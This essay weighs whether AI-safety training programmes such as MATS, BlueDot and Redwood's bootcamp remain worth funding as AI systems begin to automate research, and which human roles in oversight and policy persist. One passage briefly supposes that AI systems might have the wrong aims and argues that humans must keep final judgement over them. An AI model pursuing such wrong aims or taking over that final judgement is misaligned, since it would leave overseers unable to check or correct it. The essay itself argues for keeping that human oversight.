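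Some of the people in Bergal's career histories moved into AI safety work very quickly. Max Nadeau went to a workshop in California as a student, expecting to stay for three days. A researcher he met there offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood's machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He stayed for six weeks and then became an intern at Redwood. Adam Kaufman met Shlegeris on a retreat for Harvard's student group, joined MATS with Redwood as his host, and took time off from his degree to keep working there.

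Bergal says she partly cherry-picked these people. They also had some relevant background already. Nadeau, for example, had learned practical machine learning at university. People who need only an introduction, a mentor or a small grant can be useful within months, but someone who still has to learn to program will usually take much longer.

Kidd's estimate is less favourable. He told Thomas-Walters's readers that the most valuable results, such as new organisations, leading jobs and influential research, usually come 6 to 18 months after MATS ends. Since the programme lasts three months, that is 9 to 21 months after it starts. At a hazard of 0.25 per year, there is a 17 to 35% chance that human contributions stop mattering before those results arrive. This substantially reduces the expected value of the training, but most of it remains.

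### The automation objection

The calculation so far assumes that recruits stay fully useful until the day when no human researcher is useful. One participant in the discussion of Bergal's post expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028 and guessed that half of the next year's newcomers would never catch up with it at research. Newcomers improve as they learn, but AI systems improve faster, so the participant would already put less effort into introductory programmes.

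Falling behind could also stop newcomers from learning. Experienced researchers take on juniors partly because juniors do useful work. If an AI system does that work better, mentors lose this reason to take on juniors, who then never get the experience they need to become senior. Newcomers might instead manage teams of AI agents, but the same participant thought an agent would soon be able to do that job too, unless the manager already knew a good deal about AI safety.

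Evidence from late 2026 has strengthened the objection the participant raised in March. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, described the company's plan to build an automated AI researcher. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had reached its earlier target, a "research intern". eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes this as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. A fellow's first project under a mentor often consists of such tasks.

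OpenAI's agents do bounded parts of a project while people decide what needs doing, so people who can choose tasks and check results are still valuable. But OpenAI has so far kept to its timetable, which eWeek reports its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in October 2025. He predicted that the company would have an intern-level system by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028.

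Research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and interpret them, usually takes years of practice to acquire, so it protects experienced researchers from automation better than it protects newcomers. That protection lasts only until AI systems have taste too. In his January interview, Kidd said that people who think alignment requires serious research taste would probably consider the AI systems of the time nowhere near good enough.

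If AI becomes better than both trainers and trainees at choosing experiments, a six-month course may not close the gap. Technical training would then lose value, but so would the research that experienced people give up to teach. AI progress is therefore a reason to favour direct work over training only while experts can still contribute but their students would be ready too late.

### What people can still add

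Some people who replied to the objection accepted that AI will do most of the research. One participant thought that people in AI safety do very little of their good through research. In this view, they do more by helping others understand the situation and the possible responses, and by building or deploying tools that help governments and companies coordinate. The person who raised the objection agreed that it applies much less to policy and communication.

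These jobs are harder to automate partly because people have to trust whoever does them. A minister may want advice from somebody who can answer for it, and people have to negotiate and enforce laws. Oversight also needs someone to decide what AI systems may do, check whether the evidence of their safety is good enough, and take responsibility if it isn't. AI can help with all of this, but if AI systems might have the wrong aims, letting them make the final judgement assumes that problem is already solved.

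Even if AI systems do most of the research, there is good reason to train some overseers and policy staff, though it is unclear how many. A few hundred well-placed people might be enough to supervise research that once needed thousands. They would need enough technical knowledge to notice when an AI system's work is wrong, which people have usually gained by doing research. Training programmes may therefore have to keep teaching research even when they no longer expect graduates to do much of it.

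Another reply was that newcomers can use the same AI systems as everyone else. eWeek reports that OpenAI's agents do 3.1 days of work for each day a person works, though this measures how much work the company hands to them, not how many researchers they could replace. A newcomer with such agents may achieve far more than an expert could a few years ago. But the newcomer's own contribution is the difference between what the agents achieve with and without the newcomer, which could be small even if the total is impressive.

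Newcomers also have to pay for AI agents from limited budgets. A MATS fellow receives a computing budget of $12,000 for twelve weeks, about $200 per working day. If a fellow's results depend mainly on how many agents they can run, a funder might do better to buy computing power for an experienced researcher than to train another fellow.

AI tools make training harder to justify only if they help experienced people more than beginners. If agents triple the output of both trainer and trainee, the trainer gives up three times as much work but the trainee produces three times as much, so the number of recruits needed to make training worthwhile stays the same. Agents that write code may help beginners more, because beginners no longer need a skill that used to take years to learn, while agents that need close supervision may help experts more, because experts are better at noticing mistakes.

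Kidd's interview suggests that employers' needs are already changing. MATS distinguishes between "iterators", who develop existing lines of research through experiments, "connectors", who define new ones and often found organisations, and "amplifiers", who help research teams grow. Employers have mostly wanted iterators, but that has begun to change as organisations get larger and coding agents make the engineering easier. A programme that trained good iterators in 2023 could keep the same placement rate for a while and still be preparing people for the jobs most likely to disappear.

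### Which programmes to keep, and where "any stage" fails

Short programmes for people who already have most of the skills or influence they need stay worthwhile longest. A two-week workshop for officials, journalists or experienced managers takes little time, and participants can use what they learn in their current jobs. The economics courses for federal judges worked quickly for the same reason. Bergal would like to fund several projects of this kind, including workshops for policymakers and academics, events that bring opposing camps together, and programmes for mid-career professionals. Training new grantmakers and research managers also stays worthwhile, as long as they have already done similar work in previous jobs.

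Introductory courses are harder to judge. They can be very cheap, and BlueDot's result suggests that a small share of its students can be enough to justify a course. Anyone who expects human contributions to matter for another ten years should keep running these courses. Someone who expects about three years should run them mainly for adults who could change jobs soon, and leave out most school pupils and first-year students.

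Large technical fellowships for beginners have the weakest case in late 2026 because they compete directly with AI agents, depend on scarce mentors, and already produce more graduates than the field can hire. The best of them may still be worth running. MATS, for example, may be an excellent investment if a few of its fellows go on to found organisations like Apollo. But its hundredth fellow adds much less value than its tenth, and another programme of the same kind would probably draw on the same mentors and employers.

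Capacity building cannot stay worthwhile indefinitely if there is a fixed date after which human work no longer matters. With a year left, a full-time trainer on a six-month programme must bring in one additional recruit to make up for the trainer's own lost work. This rises to three recruits with eight months left and six with seven months left. With six months or less, no number is enough because the recruits finish training too late. A four-year degree stops being worthwhile four years before the date, much earlier than a two-week workshop does.

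Nobody will know in advance when junior technical research will lose its value, so funders have to act on the chance that the date is close. If OpenAI met its March 2028 target and that ended the value of such research, someone who began a six-month fellowship in January 2027 would have about eight useful months afterward, and a new PhD student would have none after graduating. If the target slipped by five years, the fellow would have more than five and a half useful years and the student more than two.

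Building capacity can also stop being worthwhile long before any deadline, if recruits cannot find work or if training them takes up the only people able to do urgent research. A funder should then pay for jobs or for the research itself until the shortage changes. Even then, a researcher may do more good by spending one afternoon a week with a promising newcomer than on another experiment. Greenblatt wants more of this kind of capacity building.
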